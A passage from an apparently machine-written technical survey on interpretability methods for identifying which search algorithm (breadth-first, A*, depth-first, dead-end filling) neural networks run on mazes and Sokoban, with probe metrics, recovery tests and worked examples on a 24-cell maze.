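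The order in which marks disappear helps identify the algorithm. Marks on a frontier disappear from the junction outwards, while depth-first search's retreating path and dead-end filling both lose cells from the tip inwards. Earlier steps distinguish these two, because depth-first search has to mark T1 before T7 and works on one branch at a time, while filling starts with every cell marked and shortens all three branches at once.

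Reversing the signs of a probe for open cells makes it mark the cells that filling has closed. That set only grows, so it could be mistaken for a visited set. But reversing the probe doesn't change the order within a branch. Any search that begins outside the branch and expands only nodes it has generated must expand T1 before T2, T2 before T3, and so on, so it can't reach T7 first under any tie-breaking rule or alignment. The order is lost only if the network covers the whole branch between two readings.

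Lengthening the branch also helps to separate filling from a forward search. If T gains one cell beyond T7, breadth-first search still expands T1 in layer 1, but filling closes every cell of the old branch one round later, so T1 closes in the eighth round instead of the seventh. This test could help with the maze network of Schwarzschild and colleagues, whose early output showed two routes from the start and whose later output showed one. If the network fills dead ends, the wrong route should stay in the output longer when its far end is extended.

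In an example from Earle and colleagues, the starting state of the marks matters. Their hand-coded breadth-first search floods the maze from both the start and the goal, and a fixed weight keeps every flooded cell flooded. On the 24-cell maze, the two floods would meet at P4 after four updates. By then T1 to T4 would be flooded, and they would stay flooded while other channels traced the path.

Their trained networks behaved differently. In one pictured example, a network first activates every open cell, then strengthens the cells between start and goal and gradually weakens the rest. The caption of another picture describes activation spreading from both the start and the goal and meeting in the middle. If the first description is right, the tips of distant dead ends are active before a front from the start or goal could reach them. It would still be unclear whether the dead-end cells fade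 from the tips inwards or all at once. Pure dead-end filling is unlikely because the training mazes were made by placing walls at random, which generally leaves loops.

### A model that learned to fill dead ends

Hoover and colleagues' energy model, CRAM, is a clearer case of dead-end filling because its state can be read without a probe. Every open cell is either on or off, and the cells that are on at the end form the answer. An energy function assigns an energy to each cell's state and to each pair of states in neighbouring cells. The basic version has 18 learned parameters, which are the same for every position in the maze, and each cell interacts only with the eight cells around it.

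Hoover and colleagues trained CRAM on 1,000 solved mazes from Maze-Unique, the set of perfect mazes. Training lowered the energy of each cell's correct state relative to the alternative, with all other cells set to their correct states. The training data therefore contained finished paths but no record of a search. To solve a new maze, CRAM starts with every open cell on, and keeps the walls off and the start and goal on throughout. It then repeatedly flips a random cell that isn't in its lowest-energy state, until no such cell is left.

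A simplified energy shows why this fills dead ends. Its two numbers are chosen for illustration and aren't CRAM's learned values:

E = 1.5 × (number of cells that are on) − (number of adjacent pairs that are both on).

Switching off a cell that has m neighbours on changes E by m − 1.5. A cell with one such neighbour therefore switches off, and a cell with two stays on. The 24-cell maze has 23 links, so E starts at 36 − 23 = 13. Each of the 15 cells in the dead ends lowers E by 0.5 when it switches off, which brings E to 5.5. Only the path is then on, and no single change lowers E further. The model picks cells at random, so it might switch off A5 before or after T7, but it always switches off T7 before T6.

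The empty board, with only S and G on, has a lower energy than the path. Its simplified E is 3. Hoover and colleagues found the same with the learned energy in every maze they used for development. In the simplified version, a search that began with the empty board would never leave it, because switching on a cell next to S would raise E by 0.5. The learned energy therefore produces dead-end filling only with the all-on start and the one-cell moves, both of which the researchers supplied.

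CRAM solved all 1,000 Maze-Unique test mazes in each of three training runs, with at most 290 moves per maze. A network can evidently solve every perfect maze in a test set without searching from either end or computing any distance.

The pruning rule also explains why the basic model solved none of the Maze-Hard test mazes. Every cell in a loop has at least two open neighbours, so filling cannot start there.

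The extended version, with its distance-like hidden layer, failed on only one Maze-Hard test maze, the same one in all three training runs. A six-cell dead end next to the path stayed on. Hoover and colleagues explain that these cells kept one another on through the learned costs between neighbours. Breadth-first search and A* trace parent pointers back from the goal, which gives a single line of cells with no side branches. A leftover dead end therefore suggests pruning, though a blurry or uncertain output could also produce one.

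CRAM shows that a network can learn a pruning rule from solved mazes alone. Its costs reach only one cell in each direction and its search begins with everything on, so its design left it few other ways to solve a maze. The result therefore gives little reason to expect the same rule in a larger network trained on the same mazes.

### A network that takes back part of its plan

In a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, marks disappear for a different reason. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network from the same family as the agent Bush and colleagues probed, and read its plans from individual channels of the hidden state. A high value at a square in one of these "path channels" means that a box or the player will later move from that square in the channel's direction. They classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels.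 When they erased what those channels had stored from the previous step, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The network builds its plans from the boxes and the targets at once, as Bush and colleagues had inferred from their probes. The plans grow through convolution weights that pass activation from one square to the next. Suppose a straight piece of plan runs through squares 1, 2, 3 and so on, with activation p(i) at square i. In simplified form, the weights that carry activation towards lower-numbered squares make the update

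p(i) ← p(i) + w · p(i + 1), with w > 0.

If p(i + 1) is positive, the plan grows into square i. If a wall makes p(i + 1) negative, the same weight lowers p(i), and further updates can carry the decrease back along the piece, so the network needs no separate mechanism for retreat.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20-by-20 level. A plan growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could go straight or turn. The weights for going straight are larger, so it went straight, turned a corner further along and hit a wall. Negative activation then spread from the wall back towards the corner and weakened the plan at the junction. The other exit became active, and the plan extended along it until it met the piece growing from the box.

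The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the negative values near the wall with positive values of the same size. The plan no longer retreated, and the network tried to connect the two pieces through the wall. They then made the same change in cases from 512 levels where a plan's activation had fallen by more than half in one step after a neighbouring square became negative. The change prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for channels that represent moves far in the future, but in only 48.9% for channels that represent the next ten or so moves. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activation in the short-term channels, such as suppressing rival directions on the same square.

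This is stronger evidence than a decoded sequence of marks, because Taufeeque and colleagues changed the proposed cause and observed the result. But they selected cases that already showed a negative neighbour followed by a sharp fall, so the percentages measure how often the negative value caused the fall in such cases, not what share of all abandoned plans the mechanism explains.

The retreat resembles the current path of a depth-first search, which also shrinks from its far end back to a junction before the search tries another exit. Unlike depth-first search, the network extends several pieces at once, from both boxes and targets. It also leaves a branch for a different reason than A* does. A* leaves when f rises, which may happen long before it reaches a wall, and it needs a running path cost to compute f. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two unfinished plans, one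 for a path of length 13 and one for a path of length 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer path. When the longer plan was missing three squares and the shorter was missing two, it chose the shorter. The choice depended on how soon a plan connected, which is hard to reconcile with a stored path cost.

This network also deletes each move from its plan once the player has made it, so a plan being carried out shrinks from the end nearest the player. A rejected plan shrinks from the obstacle. Counting the marks that disappear is not enough to tell the two apart, but a researcher can do so by looking at the direction of deletion or checking whether the player has just moved.

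Dead ends in Sokoban differ somewhat from those in a maze. The player can push a box but never pull it, so the graph of game positions is directed, and a box in a corner away from any target can make the level unsolvable. The retreat described here happens in the network's plan, before the player commits to a push. The network has to drop only one part of the plan, and the game position doesn't change.

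The main components probably don't depend on one lucky training run. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, extension weights and suppression between rival directions in four other networks trained from different random starting points. They didn't repeat the test at the wall in those networks, so the evidence for backtracking comes mostly from one network. All five networks play the same game and share an architecture in which a plan spreads through local convolutions. A transformer that reads a maze as text has no such grid of neighbouring squares and might handle a dead end quite differently.

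The network solved the 20-by-20 level but failed on the 30-by-30 and 40-by-40 versions because activation faded as the plan grew longer. Strengthening the recurrent weights allowed it to solve the 40-by-40 version, but a larger increase left the plan stuck in a loop, unable to backtrack. Depth-first search with a visited set can't get stuck in such a loop because it never enters the same cell twice.

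## Measuring agreement in membership, order and timing

A* and greedy best-first search treat the T branch of the 24-cell maze very differently, but their final visited sets can differ by only one cell. How well a decoded state appears to fit an algorithm therefore depends on whether the researcher compares the cells visited, the order of the visits, or the network step at which a probe can first read each cell. For the values below, A* breaks ties in favour of low h and neither algorithm expands A2, so A* visits 16 cells and greedy search visits 17.

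### Overlap of the final visited sets

The Jaccard overlap of two sets is the number of cells in both divided by the number in at least one. Breadth-first search visits 21 cells, including all 16 that A* visits, so their overlap is 16/21 = 0.76. Breadth-first search and backward chaining share only the nine cells of the path and together cover all 24 cells of the maze, so their overlap is 9/24 = 0.38. For A* and greedy search the overlap is 16/17 = 0.94.

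| Decoded set | Breadth-first | A* | Greedy | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search (21 cells) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| A* (16) | 0.76 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Greedy search (17) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Backward chaining (12) | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Every open cell (24) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Only the path (9) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The last two rows show trivial decoders that do no search. One marks every open cell and scores 0.88 against breadth-first search, higher than A* or greedy search. The other marks only the finished path and scores 0.75 against backward chaining, far higher than any forward search. An overlap of 0.8 therefore means little unless the researcher also reports these two decoders' scores on the same mazes.

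Chance overlap is also high in a maze. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) estimates the overlap of two random sets of k items from a pool of N as k/(2N − k). Its sets are parts of a language model, typically 200 connections out of 32,491, so the chance overlap is 0.003. In a maze, two random sets of 16 cells out of 24 would overlap by about 0.50.

Comparing the sets during the run separates the algorithms better. After eight expansions, greedy search has visited S and all seven T cells, while A* has visited S, T1 to T5, P1 and A1. The overlap is 0.6, compared with 0.94 at the end. Breadth-first search and backward chaining have no cell in common after layer 3.

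### Order of expansion

Kendall's τ compares two orders pair by pair. A pair of cells is concordant if both orders put the same cell first, and discordant if they put different cells first. Without ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs),

which is +1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Breadth-first search expands P1 to P7 in ascending order and backward chaining expands them in descending order. All 21 pairs are discordant, so τ is −1, although both searches visit all seven cells and their overlap there is perfect. A network that searches forward would score +1 against breadth-first search on these cells. But so would A* and greedy search, because every forward search must follow the path in that order. On the path cells, τ shows only the direction.

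Ties need care, because breadth-first search doesn't fix an order within a layer. What it fixes is

S | P1, T1, A1 | P2, T2, A2 | P3, T3, A3 | …

with each layer between two bars. *A consensus set for the aggregation of partial rankings* (2025) calls such a ranking with ties a bucket order. The 21 visited cells form 210 pairs, and 17 of those pairs lie within a layer. Suppose a researcher runs breadth-first search twice, the second time with the neighbour order reversed, and ranks the cells exactly as each queue released them. The two runs then disagree on all 17 pairs, and τ is (193 − 17)/210 = 0.84. A network that followed the first rule would lose 0.16 against the second, although both are breadth-first search.

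Treating the layers as ties removes the penalty, but it also lowers the ceiling. As *Swap distance minimization in SOV languages. Cognitive and mathematical foundations* (2023) proves, plain τ can't exceed 1 minus the share of tied pairs, here 1 − 17/210 = 0.92. A common correction, in the form that *Interplay Between Hierarchy and Centrality in Complex Networks* (2021) gives for ranking nodes in a network, is

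τ_b = (n_c − n_d) / √((n_c + n_d + x)(n_c + n_d + y)),

where n_c and n_d count the concordant and discordant pairs, x the pairs tied only in the first order and y those tied only in the second. A network that expands one cell at a time in perfect breadth-first order still gets only 193/√(193 × 210) = 0.96, because it orders cells that the reference leaves tied.

This correction gives no credit for ties that the decoder gets right, because a pair tied in both orders drops out of the formula. *Ties Matter* (2023) examines how researchers evaluate automatic scoring metrics. In its example with 15 pairs, one metric gets one pair wrong and another gets six wrong, but the existing versions of τ rate the first metric about the same as the second, or lower.

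A simpler remedy for search algorithms is to drop every pair that the reference algorithm leaves tied, and to count a pair as zero if the reference orders it but the decoded state doesn't. A network that marks a whole layer at once and one that works through a queue can then both score +1 against breadth-first search, while one that marks the whole maze at once scores 0.

Most of the remaining pairs are still uninformative because the candidates agree on them. The next table gives τ_b for the cells that both algorithms expand, and the number of pairs that they expand in opposite orders however ties are broken.

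| Algorithms | τ_b on shared cells | Pairs always in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, A* | 0.73 | 3 |
| Breadth-first search, greedy | 0.56 | 27 |
| A*, greedy | 0.90 | 6 |
| Any forward search, backward chaining | −1 | 36 |

The six pairs that A* and greedy search order differently each combine P1 or A1 with T4, T5 or T6. On these six pairs τ is −1, but they hardly lower τ over all 120 pairs of shared cells. For breadth-first search and A*, the three pairs are P1 and T2, A1 and T2, and P2 and T3. Scoring only such pairs widens the gap from 0.90 versus 1 to −1 versus +1.

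### When each layer becomes decodable

To measure timing, the researcher trains a separate probe for each algorithm layer d and network step t. Each probe uses the activations at step t to predict whether a node lies in layer d. Its accuracy on new mazes goes into row d and column t of a matrix. The sketch below shows three ideal results for a network that advances one layer per step, where # marks a layer that the probe can decode.

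```
           search that keeps    search that keeps    finished
           only its front       its visited set      distance field
step       1 2 3 4              1 2 3 4              1 2 3 4
layer 1    # . . .              # # # #              # # # #
layer 2    . # . .              . # # #              # # # #
layer 3    . . # .              . . # #              # # # #
layer 4    . . . #              . . . #              # # # #
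```

Distant layers can be decoded from the first step only if the field is already finished, so the early columns distinguish a stored field from a running search. Earle and colleagues built a breadth-first network by hand, with an "age" channel that counts the updates since the flood reached each cell. The network runs a search, but every layer can be decoded from its last state, just as from a stored field.

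Raw accuracy is misleading because layers differ in size. Layer 8 of the 24-cell maze contains only G, so a probe that always outputs "no" is right for 23 of 24 cells, or 96%. Layer 1 has three cells, so the same probe scores 88%. Averaging the accuracy on cells inside the layer with the accuracy on cells outside it gives this probe 50% for both layers.

Cheng and Zhang use representational similarity analysis to fill a similar matrix without training probes. For each pair of problems, they measure how much the activations at position t differ and how much the algorithm's states at depth d differ. The entry R_d(t) is the rank correlation between the two sets of differences. For forward search, the state at depth d is the set of nodes that a path of exactly d links can reach from the root. The links in their graphs run one way and never form a cycle. In an ordinary maze, the same definition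 would let the search turn around, so S would reappear at depth 2, and a researcher would have to use layers instead.

### The diagonality score

Cheng and Zhang summarise the matrix in one number, which they call diagonality. They first replace the entries of each row by ranks scaled from 0 to 1,

r_d(t) = (rank of R_d(t) in row d − 1) / (n_d − 1),

where n_d is the number of defined entries in the row. They then compute three sums over the depths 0 to D:

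S_static = max over t of Σ_d r_d(t)

S_top = Σ_d max over t of r_d(t)

S_fwd = max over t_0 ≤ t_1 ≤ … ≤ t_D of Σ_d r_d(t_d)

S_static uses the best single position for all depths, S_top the best position for each depth separately, and S_fwd the best sequence of positions that never moves backward. The score is

diagonality = (S_fwd − S_static) / (S_top − S_static),

or 0 if the denominator is 0. It equals 1 if a sequence that never moves backward reaches the maximum of every row. Pauses and jumps cost nothing, so the network doesn't have to advance one layer per step.

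The numerator can't be negative, because staying at one position is also a sequence that never moves backward, so S_fwd is at least as large as S_static. Random errors can therefore raise the score above zero but never push it below, which makes the average score for noise positive. With two depths, six positions and entries in random order, the score is a perfect 1 if the maximum of the first row lies to the left of the maximum of the second. This happens in 15 of the 36 possible arrangements of the two maxima, or 42% of the time.

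With more depths, a perfect score by chance becomes rare, but the score is still maximised over many sequences. Cheng and Zhang's latent reasoning models have six positions, and a problem of eight links has nine depths, so there are C(14, 9) = 2,002 nondecreasing sequences, of which only six stay at one position. Their model that writes out its reasoning contributes 21 positions, which allows about 10 million sequences for the same nine depths. The score expected from noise therefore has to be computed separately for each model and number of links.

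A permutation baseline supplies that value. One version pairs each problem's activations with the algorithm state of another, randomly chosen problem and recomputes the whole matrix, repeating this many times. It shows what the score would be if the activations carried no information about the search. Another version shuffles the columns of the original matrix. Only S_fwd can change under this shuffle, while S_static and S_top stay the same, so it tests whether the order of the positions matters. With six positions, all 720 orders can be tried.

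Diagonality has two further limits. First, it replaces the correlations with ranks, so a row that varies between 0.01 and 0.02 counts as much as one that varies between 0.1 and 0.9. Cheng and Zhang note that the score measures the ordering of the alignment, not its strength. Second, if a network keeps every layer it has visited, as in the middle panel of the sketch, the last position decodes all layers as well as any other position. S_static then equals S_top and the score is 0, even though the network ran a perfect breadth-first search. So although a high score is consistent with a moving front, a low score doesn't rule out a search that retains visited layers. For a network that might keep its visited set, researchers can instead record the first step at which each layer becomes decodable and test whether that step rises with depth.

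### How much evidence each node provides

Overlap and τ are descriptive, and neither says how strongly the data favour one algorithm over another. A likelihood ratio does. Let ε be the probability that the probe misreads a node. As in the earlier example with 5% error, each reading of a discriminating node multiplies or divides the odds between two algorithms by (1 − ε)/ε. If the network really runs one of the two, the average gain in the logarithm of the odds for the right one is

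(1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε) − ε ln((1 − ε)/ε) = (1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε).

When the error rate ε is 0.1, the gain is 0.8 × 2.197 = 1.76 nats (units of the natural logarithm). It falls to 0.83 nats at ε = 0.2 and to 0.08 at ε = 0.4. Nodes on which both algorithms agree contribute nothing, so a long shared path doesn't dilute the result as it does with Jaccard overlap.

Four nodes separate breadth-first search from A* on the 24-cell maze: T7, A3, A4 and A5. If each reading has an independent 10% chance of error, the four together provide 7.0 nats of evidence on average, or odds of about 1,100 to 1. All four readings are correct with probability 66%, which gives odds of 6,561 to 1. With probability 29% one is wrong and the odds drop to 81 to 1. In about 5% of cases two wrong readings cancel the two correct ones.

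Errors on A3, A4 and A5 are probably correlated, since the three cells are neighbours. If the probe always misread all three together, they would count as a single observation, and the evidence would be 3.5 nats, or odds of about 34 to 1, while the formula would still give 7. To limit this problem, a researcher can treat each branch as one observation and compute uncertainty by resampling whole mazes rather than cells. The researcher can estimate the error rate from cells on which the candidates agree. For the forward searches, the nine path cells show how often the probe misses a visited cell, and B1 to B3 show how often it marks an unvisited one.

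Letting a candidate use whichever of 2,002 alignments fits best also makes a good fit more likely by chance, so the evidence required may rise by as much as ln 2,002 = 7.6 nats. This is more than the four discriminating nodes provide on one maze. If the researcher uses the same alignment for all mazes, the increase applies only once. Selecting the alignment on half the mazes and testing it on the other half avoids most of the increase.

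Testing on new data is a weaker safeguard if the mapping from activations to algorithm states is very flexible. Sutter and colleagues report that their learned mappings achieved near-perfect agreement with an algorithm even on unseen test data. They suggest linear mappings if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant quantities linearly. Otherwise, they expect researchers will need to trade accuracy against the complexity of the mapping.

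### Recovery tests on simulated traces

Before applying such a comparison to a trained network, a researcher can check whether it identifies known algorithms. Psychologists and neuroscientists do this when they fit competing models to human data, and Wilson and Collins (2019) offer a beginner's guide to such modeling in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. In a model-recovery test, they simulate data from every candidate model, fit all the candidates to each simulated dataset, and count how often the procedure selects the model that generated the data. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* describes such a test with 200 virtual participants per model. The result is a confusion matrix, which shows the fraction of each model's datasets that the procedure assigns to each candidate, so every diagonal entry is 1 if recovery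 is perfect.

The same test works for visited sets. The next table gives the exact probabilities for the 24-cell maze when the test uses only the final visited set, errors are independent with a rate of 10%, and the algorithm with the highest likelihood wins. The table splits equal likelihoods evenly and omits A2, which depends on tie-breaking.

| Algorithm that produced the set | Selected: breadth-first | Selected: A* | Selected: greedy | Selected: backward |
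|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| A* | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Greedy search | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Backward chaining | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the confusion is between A* and greedy search, because one misreading of T7 is usually enough to select the wrong algorithm. Lengthening the T branch by two cells, as in the earlier design, would reduce this confusion from 10% to about 3%, because two of three readings would then have to be wrong.

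Simulated noise has to resemble the real noise. If the errors on A3, A4 and A5 always occur together, the rate of correct selection falls from 0.96 to 0.90 for breadth-first search and from 0.89 to 0.81 for A*, although the error rate per cell is still 10%. *Category-like representation of statistical regularities allows for stable distractor suppression*, a study of attention, found a larger effect. With little noise, its procedure identified three of four models in every simulation. When the noise matched that of real participants, the procedure usually misidentified two of the models and identified a third model correctly in only 67% of simulations. For a network, realistic noise could be simulated by copying the probe's errors on a quantity with known values, in whole patches of the maze so that neighbouring errors stay together.

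The test should also include the hardest version of each comparison. The simulations in *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings* used parameter values chosen to make the competing models' predictions as similar as possible, with correlations of about 0.93. For A* against breadth-first search, the equivalent is to break ties in favour of low g.

### Networks built to run a known algorithm

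Simulated traces test the comparison but not the probe, which needs activations to read. Hand-built networks provide activations, and because their weights are set to execute a chosen algorithm, the right answer is known in advance. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns readable programs into transformer weights for this purpose.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024), in *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers*, constructed transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. The input is a matrix with one row per node and an extra row that holds variables for the whole search. One column flags the nodes the search has visited. The network for breadth-first search has 17 layers and the one for depth-first search has 15. Both give each newly found neighbour a priority number and expand the node with the lowest number. In breadth-first search the numbers rise over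 time, so the oldest node comes first and the frontier acts as a queue. In depth-first search they fall, so the newest node comes first and the frontier acts as a stack. A probe and metric that can't distinguish these two networks can't detect differences in the order of expansion.

These networks also test the alignment. Finding the lowest priority takes more passes on larger graphs, and the visited set doesn't change during those passes. A researcher who assumed that the search advances one layer of the maze per pass would reject breadth-first search for a network that executes it exactly.

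For A*, Yonetani, Taniai and colleagues (2020), in *Path Planning using Neural A∗ Search*, wrote the whole algorithm as operations on matrices the size of the map. O marks the frontier, C the visited set, and G and H hold the values of g and h. Each step selects the frontier cell with the largest value of

exp(−(G + H)/τ),

where τ is now a temperature and not Kendall's coefficient. A small convolution then finds the neighbours of the selected cell, and masks remove walls and cells already in O or C. The original version allows diagonal moves, and a trained network supplies the cost of entering each cell. With that learned cost map, it explored on average 40.1% fewer nodes than ordinary A* on one dataset and found a shortest path in 87.7% of cases, so it is not a control for A* in that form. A control for the mazes here needs a convolution restricted to four neighbours, the Manhattan distance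 for H and a cost of 1 for every open cell. Leaving out G then produces greedy search, and setting H to zero produces breadth-first search up to ties. The three controls share one layout and differ only in how they rank the frontier.

Two versions of depth-first search differ in how they leave a dead end. Earle and colleagues' network jumps from the dead end to the next untried cell. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) constructs a two-layer transformer that walks back instead. Its first layer determines whether the current node has an unvisited neighbour, and its second layer moves either to that neighbour or to the parent. A full traversal of a tree with n nodes takes 2(n − 1) steps, which would be 46 for the 24-cell maze. The paper's network for Dijkstra's algorithm takes n − 1 steps, which would be 23 for the same maze.

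Some exact constructions can't serve as controls. *Modular Neural Computer* (Leon, 2026) compiles A* into neural modules, but the weights encode one graph of seven states. The network can't take a maze as input, and it keeps no visited set, so it stores a state twice if two routes lead to it.

Hand-built networks are probably easier to read than trained ones. In Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's design, a probe only has to find one column. Mixing the columns with a random rotation and adding noise would make the task more realistic, but the network would still differ in kind from a trained one. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings from compiled transformers may not carry over to naturally trained ones. One reason, according to Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, is that their networks rely on sharp comparisons, such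 as whether one number is smaller than another, which gradient descent has difficulty learning. They suspect that trained networks which generalise well may use algorithms that don't branch on such comparisons. Tests on hand-built networks can therefore show that a method is unreliable, but a method that passes them might still fail on a trained network.

### How analytic choices change the conclusion

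A researcher who has calibrated the method still has to choose a probe, a threshold, an alignment, a metric and a set of mazes. Mahale measured how much comparable choices matter in circuit discovery, the search for the part of a network responsible for a behaviour. Mahale studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task that Sutter and colleagues also used, finding who receives an object. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

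Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a statement. Two statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) located the behaviour in a large circuit in the early layers, and the next (28.5%) in a small circuit in the late layers. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, reduced disagreement only to 59.4%. Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, reduced it by less than 0.1 percentage points, so repeating an analysis with new seeds, a common check of robustness, would have missed almost all of this variation.

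Part of the disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, disagreement fell to 27.1%. The discovered circuits disagreed more often than random ones across all sizes (73.2% against 67.7%), but less often at equal sizes (27.5% against 42.3%). Visited sets also vary in size, so a decoder that marks the whole maze can overlap more with breadth-first search than A* does. Random sets of the same size as the decoded set are therefore a better baseline than random sets of any size.

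The percentages come from one model and one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit at all, so they don't predict how often claims about search would change. The method does transfer. A researcher lists every analysis that a competent colleague could defend, runs all of them, and reports the probability that two of them name different algorithms,

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

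where N is the number of analyses and n_c the number that name algorithm c. Suppose that 18 of 24 analyses name breadth-first search and six name A*. Then F is 0.39, even though three quarters of the analyses agree. For a large number of analyses and four candidates, F can't rise much above 0.75, so 0.39 is about half of the possible disagreement. The recovery tests give a reason to shorten the list: the researcher can drop any analysis that misidentifies the hand-built networks, provided this happens before anyone looks at its result for the trained one.

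## When the probe does the search instead of the network

A comparison method can identify every hand-built network correctly and still mislead on a trained one, because the probe may work out the search state by itself. The argument has three premises:

1. The network's activations contain the maze, the start and the goal.
2. The maze, the start and the goal determine the state of every reference algorithm at every step, given its tie-breaking rule.
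3. A strong enough probe can compute anything that its input determines.

If all three premises hold, a strong enough probe can produce the visited set of breadth-first search, A* or backward chaining from a network that computes none of them. The second premise is true by definition, because a reference algorithm is a fixed procedure with no other input. The other two depend on the network and the probe.

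### Whether the activations contain the maze

Ivanitskiy and colleagues used linear probes to read the maze from the vector at the token that starts the path. In the larger of their two transformers, where this vector has 256 numbers, the probes were more than 90% accurate at the second of twelve layers and less accurate at later ones. The outer walls are always present, which makes this figure less impressive. In a loop-free six-by-six maze, a rule that marks every outer side of a cell as a wall and every inner side as open is right for 94 of the 144 sides, or 65%.

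Some networks solve mazes without such a map. The smaller transformer, trained on mazes without forks, developed no clear map. In a larger set of trained models, some solved mazes well even though the probes found no map, but the best models did have one. In the larger transformer, the walls became easier to decode during the same periods of training when its maze-solving improved most. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this "suggestive but incomplete" evidence that the map plays a causal role.

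The premise also requires the vector to contain the start and the goal. In mazes with forks, the larger model always continued with the start cell, so the vector must contain the start by the last layer. The wall probes don't show whether the vector also contains the goal, which the model could retrieve from its input at a later token.

In a grid network, a probe usually reads one cell's activations at a time, and these may not contain the whole maze. They can still contain enough for the probe to compute breadth-first search itself, because whether a cell lies within t steps of the start depends only on cells at most t steps away, and after t iterations the networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues can draw on pixels up to 4t away. A* is harder to compute from this local information, because the order in which it expands cells depends on the goal and on how each cell ranks against distant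 cells in the frontier. A strong probe on early activations could therefore decode breadth-first search more accurately than A* even if the network does neither.

### What a linear probe can compute

A linear probe can reproduce breadth-first search on the open three-by-three grid even if the network does no search. Let x and y run from 0 to 2, starting at the top left corner, and let t be the network step. The score t − x − y − 0.5 is positive for one cell at step 1, then for three, six, eight and nine cells at steps 2 to 5. The probe could therefore decode every step of breadth-first search from a network whose activations held only coordinates and a step counter.

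Walls are a different matter. Suppose the start S is in one corner of a two-by-two block, X is in the opposite corner, and A and B are in the other two. X is within two steps of S if the links S–A and A–X are both open, or if S–B and B–X are. Now take four mazes that differ only in these links:

| Maze | Open links in the block | X visited after layer 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S–A, A–X | Yes |
| 2 | S–B, B–X | Yes |
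| 3 | S–A, S–B | No |
| 4 | A–X, B–X | No |

Each link is open in exactly one of mazes 1 and 2 and exactly one of mazes 3 and 4, so a linear probe's scores add up to the same total for both pairs. To be correct, the probe would have to give mazes 1 and 2 positive scores and mazes 3 and 4 negative scores, which is impossible if the totals are equal. A linear probe that reads only walls therefore can't compute even the second layer of a breadth-first search.

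If a linear probe reads that layer correctly from a network, something before the probe has combined the walls non-linearly. This could be a search, but a layer with random weights also produces many non-linear combinations of the walls, and a linear probe can select those that happen to fit. A multilayer probe is a small neural network, so it can form the combinations itself. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that an unrestricted probe can match any algorithm.

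### How far position alone predicts distance

When a maze never changes, the goal's position determines its distance from every cell, so a probe can learn the path distances itself from anything that identifies the goal. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn from recorded trajectories to reach goals in a fixed maze. It tested whether probes could recover path distances from three descriptions of the goal: its raw coordinates, a random projection and a learned representation. A multilayer probe scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on all three.

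The agents apparently made little use of this information. In a large maze, one type of agent succeeded 30.0% of the time when Sakib and colleagues described goals by exact path distances, and 31.9% when they used random numbers instead.

The near-perfect scores don't carry over to studies in which every maze is different, because position then no longer determines path distance. Position still predicts path distance well in some mazes. In the 24-cell maze, the Manhattan distance from the start equals the path distance for 19 cells, and the correlation is 0.88. For distances from the goal, the correlation is only 0.50, because the T and A branches are close to the goal in a straight line but not along the passages, or connect to it only by a detour through S.

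Consider a decoder that ignores the walls and marks a cell as visited after layer t if its Manhattan distance from the start is at most t. Compared with breadth-first search on the 24-cell maze, it makes these errors:

| After layer | Cells wrongly marked as visited |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | None |
| 4 | G |
| 5 | P7, G, B1 |
| 6 | P7, G, B1, B2 |
| 7 | G, B1, B2, B3 |
| 8 | B1, B2, B3 |

Over the nine layers, the decoder is right in 201 of 216 readings, or 93%. It also correctly labels T7, A3, A4 and A5, the four cells that separate breadth-first search from A*. At an assumed error rate of 10%, the earlier calculation would give odds of 6,561 to 1 for breadth-first search over A*, although the decoder has no information about any wall. A maze that separates two search algorithms therefore doesn't necessarily separate either of them from plain geometry. To do that, the maze needs cells like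 P7 and G, which are much farther from the start by path than by Manhattan distance.

### Probes on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a recurrent network with about 27 million parameters that solves mazes and Sudokus. It keeps two vectors for every cell, a high-level state and a low-level state. Each pass, called a segment, updates the low-level state four times and the high-level state twice, and the model runs up to 16 segments. After each segment, an output layer can turn the high-level state into a predicted path. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduced the model, reports that in these intermediate paths HRM appears to explore several routes at once and then eliminate the blocked or inefficient ones. The paper does not determine which algorithm the model runs.

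In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained linear probes on both states for Maze-Hard. The next table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent after the first and last segments.

| What the probe predicts | High-level state | Low-level state |
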